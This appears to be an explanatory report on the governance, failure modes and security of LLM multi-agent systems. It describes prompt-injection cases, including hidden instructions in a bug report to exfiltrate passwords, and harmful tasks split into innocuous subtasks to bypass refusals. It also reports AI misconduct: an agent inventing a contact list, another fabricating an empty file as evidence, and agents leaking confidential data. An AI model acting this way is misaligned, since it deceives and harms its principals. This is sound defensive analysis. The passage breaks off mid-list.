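# Closed and Open Multi-Agent Systems Built from Language Models: Safety and Reliability with Unknown Parties

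## What makes a multi-agent system closed or open?

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents in which each agent can affect what the others do or know. Many such systems now run on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A system is closed when one organisation chooses, configures and can stop every agent in it. It is open when its agents deal with people or agents whom the organisation did not choose and cannot inspect. In an open system, the organisation still controls its own agents, but it cannot correct outside parties' mistakes, read their records or switch off their agents. Many ordinary safeguards depend on being able to do these things.

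### Agents, principals and counterparties

An LLM agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) break the loop into steps: the model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model memory and access to particular services. A program that only sends a document through a fixed series of model calls has no such loop, so Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

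An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A counterparty is a human or agent that the agent deals with and that the principal does not control. Suppose an insurer uses three agents to settle motor claims. One reads the customer's documents, another compares the claim with the policy, and the third proposes a payment. The insurer is the principal of all three, and none is a counterparty to the others. A repair garage that disputes an estimate by email is a counterparty, and so is any agent the garage uses to write the email.

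Counterparties matter so much because a language model receives both instructions and data as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes instructions for the agent into text that it reads as data. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes prompt injection as input that tricks a model into disregarding its original instructions. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a developer asks an agent to summarise bug reports. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud passwords, send them to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent has the developer's permissions, so every step looks like ordinary work in the logs. For the insurer, the equivalent would be a repair invoice with invisible text telling the agent to approve the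 claim.

### How agents exchange messages and find each other

Agents can affect one another through a structured call from one program to another, a message in plain English, or a file they both read and edit. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent communication by whether it is with a user, another agent, or the environment of tools and data. Agents now use two open standards for much of their communication with tools and with other agents.

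The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects agents to tools. A server offers tools, data and ready-made prompts in a standard format, and the program running the model calls them at the model's request. The current specification dates from 28 July 2026. According to *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), this version removed the opening handshake and the stored session, and it lets a client find out what a server can do before doing anything else. The two lead maintainers still list a standard way to recognise agents as future work. MCP's authorisation is designed for a person to approve access in a browser.

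Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation that June, lets one agent delegate work to another. An agent publishes an "agent card" at a fixed address on its web domain, listing its provider, its skills and the ways to log in. Another agent fetches the card, authenticates itself and sends a message. It receives either an answer or a task that it can follow to completion. It cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, as *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* (Ghumare) stresses. Version 1.0 came out on 12 March 2026. By November the stable version was 1.0.1, and 1.1 was a release candidate. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the specification still defines no standard registry. An agent that does not already know which domain to look at needs a private directory or a human to tell it.

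Neither protocol makes a system open. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an employee of Eon, a cloud data company, describes how it built an assistant from several specialist agents and connected three of them through A2A when they had to run as separate programs. All of those agents belong to Eon, but agents from two firms that had never heard of each other could exchange the same messages.

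### Three tiers of shared governance

Those two cases differ in who can set and enforce the rules. Reid and colleagues therefore sort systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

In a closed system, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. Trust rests on provenance, because the organisation knows where each agent came from. In a federated system, several organisations accept common rules and govern their own agents within them, so trust depends on those shared rules. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international body has set rules for both countries. An open system has no common authority or agreed rules, so an agent either verifies what it can about the other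 party or goes without trust.

The insurer's three agents begin in a closed system. The document reader passes the claim on as a record with fixed fields, such as policy number, incident date and amount. If the fields prove inadequate, the insurer changes them. If one agent keeps misreading invoices, the insurer can check its logs, replace the model, or pause the whole pipeline. Closed systems can still fail without any outside party being involved, but somebody always has the authority to repair them.

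Then a customer sends a personal agent to file a claim. Whether the system becomes federated or open depends on the customer. Reid and colleagues classify it as federated if the customer is trusted and has agreed to the company's terms of use, with the company setting the rules. They classify it as open if the customer has not logged in or cannot be relied on to follow the terms. The insurer's first outside contact may therefore move it directly from a closed system to an open one.

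Next the insurer joins a marketplace where its agent negotiates repair prices with garages' agents. The operator decides which firms to admit, sets the message format and settles disputes. The garage wants a higher price and the insurer a lower one, and the insurer cannot see how the garage has configured its agent. But both have signed the same agreement, and either can complain to the operator. In its governance, the marketplace is therefore more closed than the case of the anonymous customer, even though more companies take part.

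Finally, a policyholder breaks down abroad, and the insurer's agent searches the open internet for a towing firm. It finds an agent card on an unfamiliar domain. The card may be accurate, or it may belong to a fraudster or to an honest firm whose agent has been compromised by a prompt injection. Reid and colleagues see two workable approaches for this tier. One is to restrict the agent so tightly that a hostile counterparty gains little. The other is to have it deal with peers that voluntarily adopt the same standards and can prove it. They consider most of the infrastructure for the second approach immature.

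By this stage the insurer has links in all three tiers. The definition classifies a connected system by its least governed link, so one ungoverned link puts the system in the open tier, however well the insurer governs the rest. This rule is sensible for safety, because an instruction from the towing firm can reach the agents that propose payments. But it is a poor description of the insurer's whole business, so a risk manager would also want to know the tier of each link.

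### What else "open" can mean

Wibowo and Polyzos also have three levels, but theirs are the single agent, the closed multi-agent system under a unified control plane, and the open "interoperable" system in which agents from different developers work together. They sort systems by architecture, asking which components an engineer has to build and secure at each level. For the open level they name four: common protocols, registration and discovery, vetting of resources, and governance. Including the single agent is useful because poisoned memory or a badly chosen tool can do damage even without a second agent. But the scheme has no federated level, so the garage marketplace and the unknown towing firm both count as interoperable systems, even though after a bad deal the insurer can turn to the marketplace's operator but possibly to nobody in the case of the towing firm.

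*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) is a plain-language summary of the Gradient report, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which commissioned the report. It states that the available controls depend entirely on how much governance the agents share, not on their architecture, task or scale. This is slightly overstated, because restricting what an agent can do is itself an architectural choice, and it is one of the two approaches the full report offers for open environments. Shared governance determines who can act after something goes wrong, but architecture also strongly affects how serious the failure becomes.

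Chen and colleagues use "open" in yet another way, classifying a product by whether strangers can extend it. Their "open agentic systems" are agents with memory, privileged access to a computer, and tools that outside developers can add. These include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Reid and colleagues instead classify an interaction by who governs it, so they mention Claude Code under all three tiers: as a company's own coding agent, as one of many agents contributing to a shared open-source project, and as an agent that calls unvetted services on the internet.

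A tool by an unknown developer brings that developer's text into the agent's loop, so a company can let in something very like a counterparty while believing that it has only installed software. Public registries already hold tens of thousands of MCP servers, according to Chen and colleagues. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

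At least five separate questions hide behind the word, and the insurer's four situations answer them differently.

| | Internal pipeline | Customer's personal agent | Marketplace | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Agents that the insurer installs | Whatever agent the customer picks | Firms that the operator admits | Anyone |
| Who owns the agents? | The insurer | The insurer and the customer | Each member firm | Often unknown |
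| Do they share goals? | Yes | In part: both want a settled claim, but may differ on the sum | In part, within agreed terms | The insurer cannot assume so |
| Can the insurer inspect the other agent? | Yes | No | As far as the rules require | No |
| Can third parties add tools? | If the insurer allows it | On the customer's side, if the customer allows it | If the rules allow it | Yes |

Agents with different owners can share a goal. Reid and colleagues give the example of a 2025 trial by Swift, the payments network, in which thirteen banks worked together to detect fraud while keeping their customers' data to themselves. Two divisions of a large company, on the other hand, can have competing targets despite having the same owner. If a vendor runs the insurer's document reader, the pipeline remains closed, because Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and the insurer as jointly deploying one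 agent.

All five questions are separate from whether a model has open weights. A developer opens a model's weights by publishing its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. The insurer could use such a model in a pipeline closed to outsiders, while an agent built on a proprietary model could deal entirely with unknown parties. Published weights also don't make a counterparty easy to inspect. The insurer would still not know whether the towing firm's agent uses that model, what instructions the firm gave it, or what it has in memory. Whether the agent software is open source is another separate question. The code for OpenClaw, a popular framework for personal agents, is public regardless of which model the user connects to it.

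The idea of an open system is much older than language models. In the 1980s the computer scientist Carl Hewitt used "open systems" for large networks of computers that grow continually, have no central point of control and hold conflicting information in different parts. Their components deal with each other at arm's length and have to negotiate. Research on multi-agent systems took up the idea. From 1996 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents wrote standards for agent messages and for directories where agents could look each other up, which is roughly what A2A does now. Artikis, Sergot and Pitt later called a society of agents open if outsiders do not know how its members work internally, the members need not share a goal, and nobody can predict their behaviour. This definition already covers two of the table's questions. Earlier agents mostly exchanged messages in formal languages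 with fixed meanings, whereas an LLM agent reads free text, and a message can change what the agent is trying to do.

### When the customer turns out to be an agent

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there. Elsewhere in the same report, they warn that companies may wrongly classify a customer-facing system as singular governance, because the customer may be using an agent. The warning is more accurate, since a company chooses where to send its own agents but has much less control over who uses a system it built for the public.

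This could happen at the insurer without anyone there approving a new deployment or changing any code. A customer gives a personal agent the password to the insurer's website and asks it to file a claim for a cracked windscreen. The agent logs in to the customer's usual account, fills in the usual form and answers follow-up questions from the insurer's service agent. Two agents with different principals are now dealing with each other. Even if the customer only asks an agent to draft the accident report and uploads the file by hand, the insurer's document reader still receives text written by an unknown party's agent.

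Companies currently have only two extreme options, according to the makers of the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for dealings between customers' agents and companies. A company can shut agents out altogether, or it can end up with an agent logged in under the customer's name, with all of the customer's powers. Companies then spend effort on detecting agents, and agents on avoiding detection. The protocol adds intermediate levels of access. A hotel, for example, might let any agent search for rooms, but show reservations only once the user has signed in and take a booking only with the user's approval. The protocol's backers include Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Dina (2026) reported in October, in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, that Stripe and Shopify are also on a rival protocol run by Visa. A company that wants to recognise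 customers' agents may therefore have to support more than one scheme.

Payment systems are somewhat ahead in identifying agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides see that an agent made a purchase rather than the cardholder in person. An insurer's claims form doesn't identify agents this way unless the insurer adopts a similar system.

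### How common each kind was in 2026

Closed deployments were the most common by a clear margin, though nobody seems to have good figures. The fullest account comes from Reid and colleagues, who spoke to people at marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. They thank ten people for these consultations, so their findings are better read as informed impressions than as a survey. As of mid-2026, they saw two dominant patterns: internal productivity agents, such as coding or research assistants, whose output a person or a test can check, and tightly restricted public-facing agents that process documents or answer questions from a handbook.

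Even within a single company, systems of deliberately connected agents were rare. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Otherwise, agents in the same company tended to interact by accident, through a calendar or document that several of them could edit. In customer service, a "router" might pass a query to a specialist agent, but often only one agent was active at a time.

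Existing federated deployments usually had an agent on only one side. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for firms such as DHL. In both cases, the other party was still largely human. Companies have long used automated systems to bid against each other in advertising auctions, but Reid and colleagues note that LLM-based agents had not yet entered the big advertising platforms they examined.

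Figures for the protocols look more impressive, but they need careful reading. *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A, but backing a standard takes little effort. In *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, the directory APIs.io found 421 providers that publish an agent card, of which 258 followed the specification. This count covers only the providers in one directory and misses agents that firms keep off the public web, but it is still small compared with the tens of thousands of public MCP servers. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, but these are calls to tools and don't measure how often two agents interact.

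Fully open interaction came mainly from consumers. OpenClaw appeared in January 2026 and Hermes, a similar open-source agent, in March. People used OpenClaw to check in to flights and work through customer-service systems, with no list of approved counterparties. Companies were far more cautious, partly because their agents, unlike a private user's, needed approval from a risk department. Reid and colleagues found it unclear whether highly autonomous agents had any viable public-facing use in business yet. Still, many firms that would not have let their own agents deal with unknown parties were beginning to receive other people's agents through services designed for humans.

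## What protects a closed system, and how does it still fail?

An organisation that governs every agent in a system can choose the agents' models, give them one goal, test them together, keep one log, enforce permissions, undo actions and switch everything off. Closed systems still fail, so openness does not cause every failure of an open system.

### What a single deployer can do

Because the insurer from the previous section chooses its own models, it can test a version before using it, keep that version until a replacement passes the same tests, and use different models for different jobs. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues advise deployers to check which agents share a base model or a prompt, especially where one model grades another's work, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

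Agents that all work for the insurer have little reason to mislead one another, and the insurer can also decide how they pass work along. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot forwards the request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the company makes the chatbot fill in a form instead, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class stop the booking until the contractor supplies the answers.

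The deployer can also test all the agents together in an isolated environment by deliberately introducing faults, such as removing a sub-agent, corrupting an intermediate result or feeding in contradictory data. It can then watch whether the system contains the fault or makes it worse. Tests of one agent at a time miss failures that only appear after several rounds of interaction. But testing the whole system takes many runs, because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes and the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents.

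When something goes wrong, an investigator can use a single log of actions, messages and intermediate results to trace the problem back to the step that caused it. But sometimes the harm comes from a combination of many actions that were each reasonable, rather than from one step.

Permissions limit what a mistaken agent can do, but an agent may get around them by asking another agent. For example, the insurer's document reader may be unable to make payments but still able to send a request to an agent that can, and that agent may treat the request as approved. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The insurer can counter it by narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and by checking authority again at payment, not only at the start.

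Rolling back to a saved state limits the damage from an error discovered late, at least for changes inside the insurer's own systems. Switching everything off is difficult because an agent may have started other agents that keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend passing the stop signal down to every sub-agent and limiting how long each agent can run, in case the signal fails.

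Many of these powers help little unless a person notices the problem. Agents can work faster than people can review, and reviewers who constantly receive approval requests start to approve them by reflex. One way to test for this is to add known errors to the requests and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Errors that spread between cooperating agents

Gradient Institute's earlier report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), deals only with closed systems. It identifies six ways such systems fail even when each agent seems safe alone.

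A cascading error starts with one agent's mistake, which later agents accept and build on. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues (2026), a manufacturer's forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. Each of these three agents does its job correctly with the number it receives. An experiment by Barrak, which Reid and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern in a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan in the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

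A handoff can also fail when the message is true. In another invented case, an agent that manages a power grid reports during a blackout that a substation is "stable", meaning no longer in danger of collapse. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand knocks the substation out again. A form with a field for how much load the substation can carry would probably have prevented this, but only if someone had thought to include it.

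Companies often add more agents so that one can catch another's mistakes, but this works poorly if the agents are copies of one model. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents that share a base model and all miss the same new scheme, so the system reports high confidence that fraudulent payments are legitimate. Using different models helps less than one might expect, because their mistakes also overlap. Kim and colleagues, whom the 2026 report cites, compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two models chose wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would choose the same one a third of the time.

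Discussion can make matters worse, because models trained to be agreeable tend to move towards the majority. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Asking each agent for its answer before it sees the others' answers reduces this pressure, but doesn't correct errors the models already share.

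The two remaining failures are mistaken assumptions about other agents and conflicting goals. An agent may not recognise that another agent lacks a fact, or has a tool the first agent needs, so the task stalls. Agents from different departments can also compete for the same resources.

A case from mid-2025 combined several of these problems. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit project AI Digest, four agents were organising an event. One of them, running OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked a Claude Sonnet agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that there were none. According to Reid and colleagues (2026), this took up more than eight hours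 of every agent's time. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from more than one company. Marking each file with its creator and source might have done more to prevent this.

### What the MAST study counted

Single cases don't show which failures are common. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks. Human experts read records of complete runs and sorted the problems into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Annotators who independently labelled the same runs agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which has 1,642 runs in the latest version.

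About 44% of the failures came from system design, 32% from misalignment between agents and 24% from verification. Design failures include repeating finished steps and not recognising when to stop. Misalignment here means agents fail to work together, for instance because one doesn't ask for a missing detail or acts against its own stated reasoning. Verification failures include stopping too early and checking the result badly or not at all. These percentages are shares of the failures found, so a deployer can't use them to estimate how often a system will fail.

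The systems mostly used models from the time of GPT-4o, so the shares may well be different now. Better models won't necessarily remove the problem, because Cemri and colleagues also improved results without changing the model. ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, solved 25.0% of a set of programming tasks with GPT-4o. Clearer role instructions raised this to 34.4%, and a redesigned workflow raised it to 40.6%. Design therefore accounted for a good part of the failures, though most tasks still failed after the redesign.

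Weak verification, at least, persists in models newer than GPT-4o. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. The study doesn't directly retest MAST, because each agent had its own principal and private files, but it gives no evidence that newer models check each other's claims unprompted.

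### How a framework can weaken safety training

Developers train models to refuse harmful tasks, but Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, found that this training often doesn't carry over when a model joins a team. Their benchmark, OS-Blind, has 300 computer tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out leads to harm. For example, a link may lead to a phishing site, or a document the user wants to forward may contain passwords. A task counts as a successful attack if the agent does something harmful in at least one of three attempts, even if the task involves no attacker.

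Attacks on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, succeeded 73.0% of the time when it worked alone. The rate rose to 92.7% in CoAct-1, a framework in which GPT-5 divided each task into subtasks and Claude carried them out. The rate was still about 91% when Claude did both jobs, so GPT-5 was not the only cause. The table gives separate rates for dangers in the environment, such as phishing pages and pop-ups, and for harm from the agent's own actions, such as leaking data.

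| Set-up | Dangers in the environment | Harm from the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet alone | 82.4% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5 plans, Claude acts | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Claude plans and acts | 93.1% | 87.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Claude plans, UI-TARS acts | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Ding and colleagues found mixed results on this loss of safety, though they call it a fundamental flaw of multi-agent systems. UI-TARS, a small open model that never refused a task when working alone, caused less harm when Claude planned its work, probably because Claude refused some of the tasks before delegating anything.

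To find out why Claude became less safe, researchers retested it on 43 tasks that it had refused alone but carried out as part of CoAct-1. The attack success rate was 27.9% when Claude received the user's original request and 79.1% when it received the full list of subtasks instead. A subtask such as "type the username" looks harmless, and even the whole list did not make the danger clear to Claude. Larger subtasks helped somewhat. In a test on 80 tasks, the planner refused 15 when it had to describe the whole job at once, but only 5 when it could assign at most two actions at a time.

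Other researchers found that the effect depends heavily on the design and the model. In a summary of their paper *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report testing 13 arrangements with a user who deliberately asks for something harmful. In browser tasks, GPT-4o completed 10% of the harmful requests as a single agent, 38% when two specialists shared the work, and 5% in a simpler arrangement that kept the plan in one place. A central coordinator was the riskiest way to connect the agents in browser tasks and the safest in programming tasks. Most multi-agent arrangements were less safe than a single agent, but no design was safest everywhere.

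Newer models did much better in these tests. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests in any arrangement, and none of the programming ones. This doesn't show that the problem Ding and colleagues found has gone away, because a model that refuses harmful requests can still miss a danger that appears partway through a harmless one. The users in their study made harmless requests, and attacks succeeded far less often when the researchers reworded those requests to be openly malicious.

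### Rules that no single agent knows

Agents can also break a company's rules when none of them could have recognised that it was making a mistake. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) calls this a context-fragmented violation. In its example, a research department has a secret project named Titan. The department's agent writes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in Titan. The marketing department's agent reads the log and drafts an email telling customers about the improvement. It doesn't know the name is confidential, because only the research department has that information.

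A violation meets their definition if each action is allowed given what the acting agent knows, but the sequence of actions breaks a rule given what all the agents know together. A check that uses only one agent's knowledge therefore cannot reliably catch such a violation. The marketing agent, for example, cannot tell the Titan email from an email about a project that is not secret. Rewording makes detection even harder. If an agent summarises the Titan fix as "improved login security", a filter that searches for the project's name will miss it.

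Wu and Gong tested eight models on 160 workflows that could lead to a violation, telling each agent only the rules its own department would know. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 13.8% of the workflows, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 21.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 21.9%, GPT-4.1 in 40.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 43.1%. GPT-5.4 broke them in 83.8%, and its smaller versions, nano and mini, in 88.1% and 97.5%. GPT-5.4 almost never completed a malicious request in Hagag and colleagues' tests, but it usually went ahead when it couldn't see the rule. The low rates probably reflect caution more than knowledge, since the models had no way to look up the missing rules.

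For a single deployer this problem is largely solvable, because somebody in the company knows each rule. Wu and Gong added a system that labels data by origin and checks with the originating department's software whether an action is allowed. Violations fell to between 3.1% and 6.2% for all eight models. However, the published accuracy figures imply that the system also blocked about ten of the benchmark's 40 legitimate workflows, a drawback the researchers do not emphasise. They designed both the benchmark and the defence, so the defence may do less well on a real company's data.

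### What changes at the organisational boundary

Two companies would find it much harder to build such a system, since each would have to answer questions about its secrets asked by software that the other controls. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, describe seven problems of this kind and argue that developers should not deploy such systems at large scale until solutions exist. Their position paper describes plausible attacks but does not measure them. The challenges are also not equally pressing. For instance, agents can learn bad goals from one another only if companies let them share what they learn.

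Collusion is harder to detect and prevent when the agents belong to different companies. A single deployer can read every message between its agents and look for signs that they are working together against its interests. Two companies may be unable to combine their logs for legal reasons, and they can't forbid their agents to coordinate, because they connected them for that purpose.

Experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues show that checks on the outcome can miss an agent's mistakes. In a dispute over a service failure, two agents agreed on a $24,000 settlement that passed all ten outcome checks, even though the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure. A single score for the result is closer to sufficient in a closed system, because all the agents serve the same principal. When agents serve different principals, each principal needs a separate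 assessment of its own agent.

The first seven rows of the table correspond to the challenges that Ko and colleagues describe. The other rows follow from Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments and from the powers of a single deployer.

| Assumption in a closed system | What removes it at the boundary | Resulting problem |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer has vetted every agent | Agents from other organisations join during a task | Unvetted grouping: a newcomer may leak data or sabotage the work |
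| One overseer can read all messages | Privacy rules and company secrecy keep logs apart | Collusion is hard to detect, and a ban would also stop useful cooperation |
| All agents serve one goal | Each agent serves its own principal | Conflicting incentives: agents may withhold or distort information |
| One organisation controls how agents learn | Each organisation sets its own rewards and updates | Self-tuning misalignment: a distorted goal can spread through shared learning |
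| The deployer can trace data to its source | Each organisation keeps separate records, and a model's output carries no label of its sources | Obscure provenance: nobody can tell which input led to an action |
| Somebody in the organisation knows every relevant rule | Each organisation knows only its own rules and part of the context | Context bypass: steps that each organisation allows can add up to a violation |
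| Messages stay on systems that the deployer controls | Messages pass through other organisations' systems | Confidentiality and integrity: outsiders may read or alter messages |
| The deployer can check an agent's claim against internal records | The counterparty's records are private | False claims can pass unchecked |
| One score shows whether the system did its job | The principals want different things | A successful deal can hide harm to one of them |
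| The deployer can undo actions and stop every agent | Each organisation controls only its own agents | Harm can continue after one side has stopped |

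## Can agents built by different developers work together without preparation?

The insurer's agent and a garage's agent may both be assigned to get a car repaired by Friday and still fail to arrange it. One may misread how the other writes dates, or each may wait for the other to confirm the booking. Such failures can happen without any deception or attack. Researchers study them with tasks in which all the agents share one goal, so conflicting interests cannot be the cause.

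Agents running on the best models of 2025 could work with unfamiliar partners on a small puzzle if they could talk freely. Agents do much worse when they cannot talk or when the task is long, and a weak partner can hold back a strong one.

### Meeting a partner for the first time

In 2010 Peter Stone and colleagues formally defined ad hoc teamwork as the problem of building an agent that works well with teammates it has never met, on a task to which all of them can contribute. People do this when they join a pick-up football game. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, point out that in most earlier research on the problem, the agents either could not talk to each other or could use only a small set of symbols that they all knew.

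Zero-shot coordination is a closely related problem. Developers build their agents separately, and the agents first interact in the test, without communicating beforehand or retraining. The developers may agree on a general principle for building agents, but not on anything specific to the task.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores to measure how well agents work together without preparation. The self-play score is an agent's average reward when it works with a copy of itself. The cross-play score is the average reward when it works with an independently built partner. Many tasks have two different roles, so the cross-play score averages over both ways of assigning them. If J(A, B) is the average reward when agent A takes the first role and agent B the second, the pair's cross-play score is ½[J(A, B) + J(B, A)]. An agent can score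 well in self-play and badly in cross-play, because two copies may share a habit that an independently built partner lacks.

### Two agents with half a map each

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models on 6-by-6 mazes. Two agents each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and together the maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move before making it, and could take only one step at a time, with a limit of 50 turns. The researchers gave them a phrase to say at the goal but otherwise left them to work out how to describe squares, share their maps and decide who would lead.

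Because the conversations had no fixed format, GPT-4.1 read each transcript and extracted the route. The researchers then tried many ways of interpreting the coordinates and kept the most favourable one. Their main score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance from the last valid position to the goal. If the shortest route is 8 steps, a pair that stops 2 steps short of the goal scores 0.75. They also counted how many mazes each pair solved completely.

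The researchers first had each model solve mazes alone, once with the whole map and once with both half-maps, to separate skill at mazes from skill at cooperation. About half of the models solved nearly every maze with the whole map, and about a third did clearly worse with the half-maps. Each model then worked with a copy of itself. Nearly all did worse than they had alone, although the two copies together had the same information as one model working alone. GPT-4.1 mini could solve the mazes alone, but two copies of it solved only 1% of them. Performance tended to drop the most for distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones.

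This drop occurred between two copies of one model, so differences between developers cannot explain it. In one failure, two Grok 3 agents were describing squares by pairs of numbers. The first agent put the row first without saying so, and the second put the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents' first exchange did not reveal the mismatch. After that, a square that one agent described as open could be a wall on the other's map.

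Stronger models often prevented this by settling the basics in the first message. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining a coordinate system, stating where the agents were, asking for the missing squares and proposing what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map symbols but set no coordinate system and didn't clearly state its starting position. Psychologists use the term "grounding" for making sure that both sides understand the same thing. Across 53 pairings, Davidson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between a pair's grounding and its score. Planning more than three moves ahead also went with better scores, but only in pairs that had done some grounding first. These correlations, which rely on labels from language models, don't prove that grounding caused the success. The prompt also told agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged some from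 checking.

The researchers next paired different models. The table shows the share of mazes solved by six of these pairs and by each model paired with a copy of itself.

| Stronger and weaker model | Two copies of the stronger | Stronger speaks first | Weaker speaks first | Two copies of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 97% | 65% | 51% | 5% |
| Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 78% | 72% | 64% |
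| Grok 3 Mini and GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% | 18% | 1% |
| o3 and GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 52% | 31% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini | 64% | 40% | 26% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 | 72% | 29% | 20% | 1% |

A strong model usually improved a weak partner's results but did not reach its own usual level, even though it could veto any bad move. Which agent spoke first also mattered, because agents tended to copy the style of the opening message. When GPT-4.1 mini began, o3 still suggested coordinates, but it planned only the next few steps instead of trying to establish the whole map.

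A pair of different models could do better than two copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 together when Gemini began, while Claude scored 0.48 with a copy of itself and Gemini scored 0.76. Claude's score with its copy was low partly because the two sometimes split up and explored separately, which the scoring could not handle. Two weak models from different developers, however, could do worse together than either did with a copy of itself.

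Since the first message has so much influence, Davidson and colleagues tried what they call relay inference, in which a strong model opens the conversation and a weaker one then takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The message could not contain the solution, because o3 had seen only half of the map. When two weak models started instead, o3 helped less the later it stepped in. The insurer could use relay inference with a garage whose model it cannot choose, paying for an expensive model only at the start of each conversation. But the insurer's agent would have to send the first message, which it cannot do when a customer's agent makes contact.

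All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 had already nearly closed the gap. Two copies of it lost hardly any performance on 10-by-10 mazes, and the researchers traced its few failures on the small mazes to their own scoring. Mazes of this size are therefore probably no longer a serious obstacle for leading models that can talk to each other.

### Guessing what a stranger's signal means

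Hayler and colleagues removed the free conversation and used nine small games, each built around one difficulty. In one, two agents have to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle fits only one of them. In another, both have to cross a bridge that collapses if they are on it together for too long. As a real-world example, the researchers cite a video of two Waymo cars stuck at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. The cars came from the same company, and they stayed stuck because they behaved similarly.

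The simplest game to analyse is Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice has four options:

- End the game at once, for a shared reward of 1.
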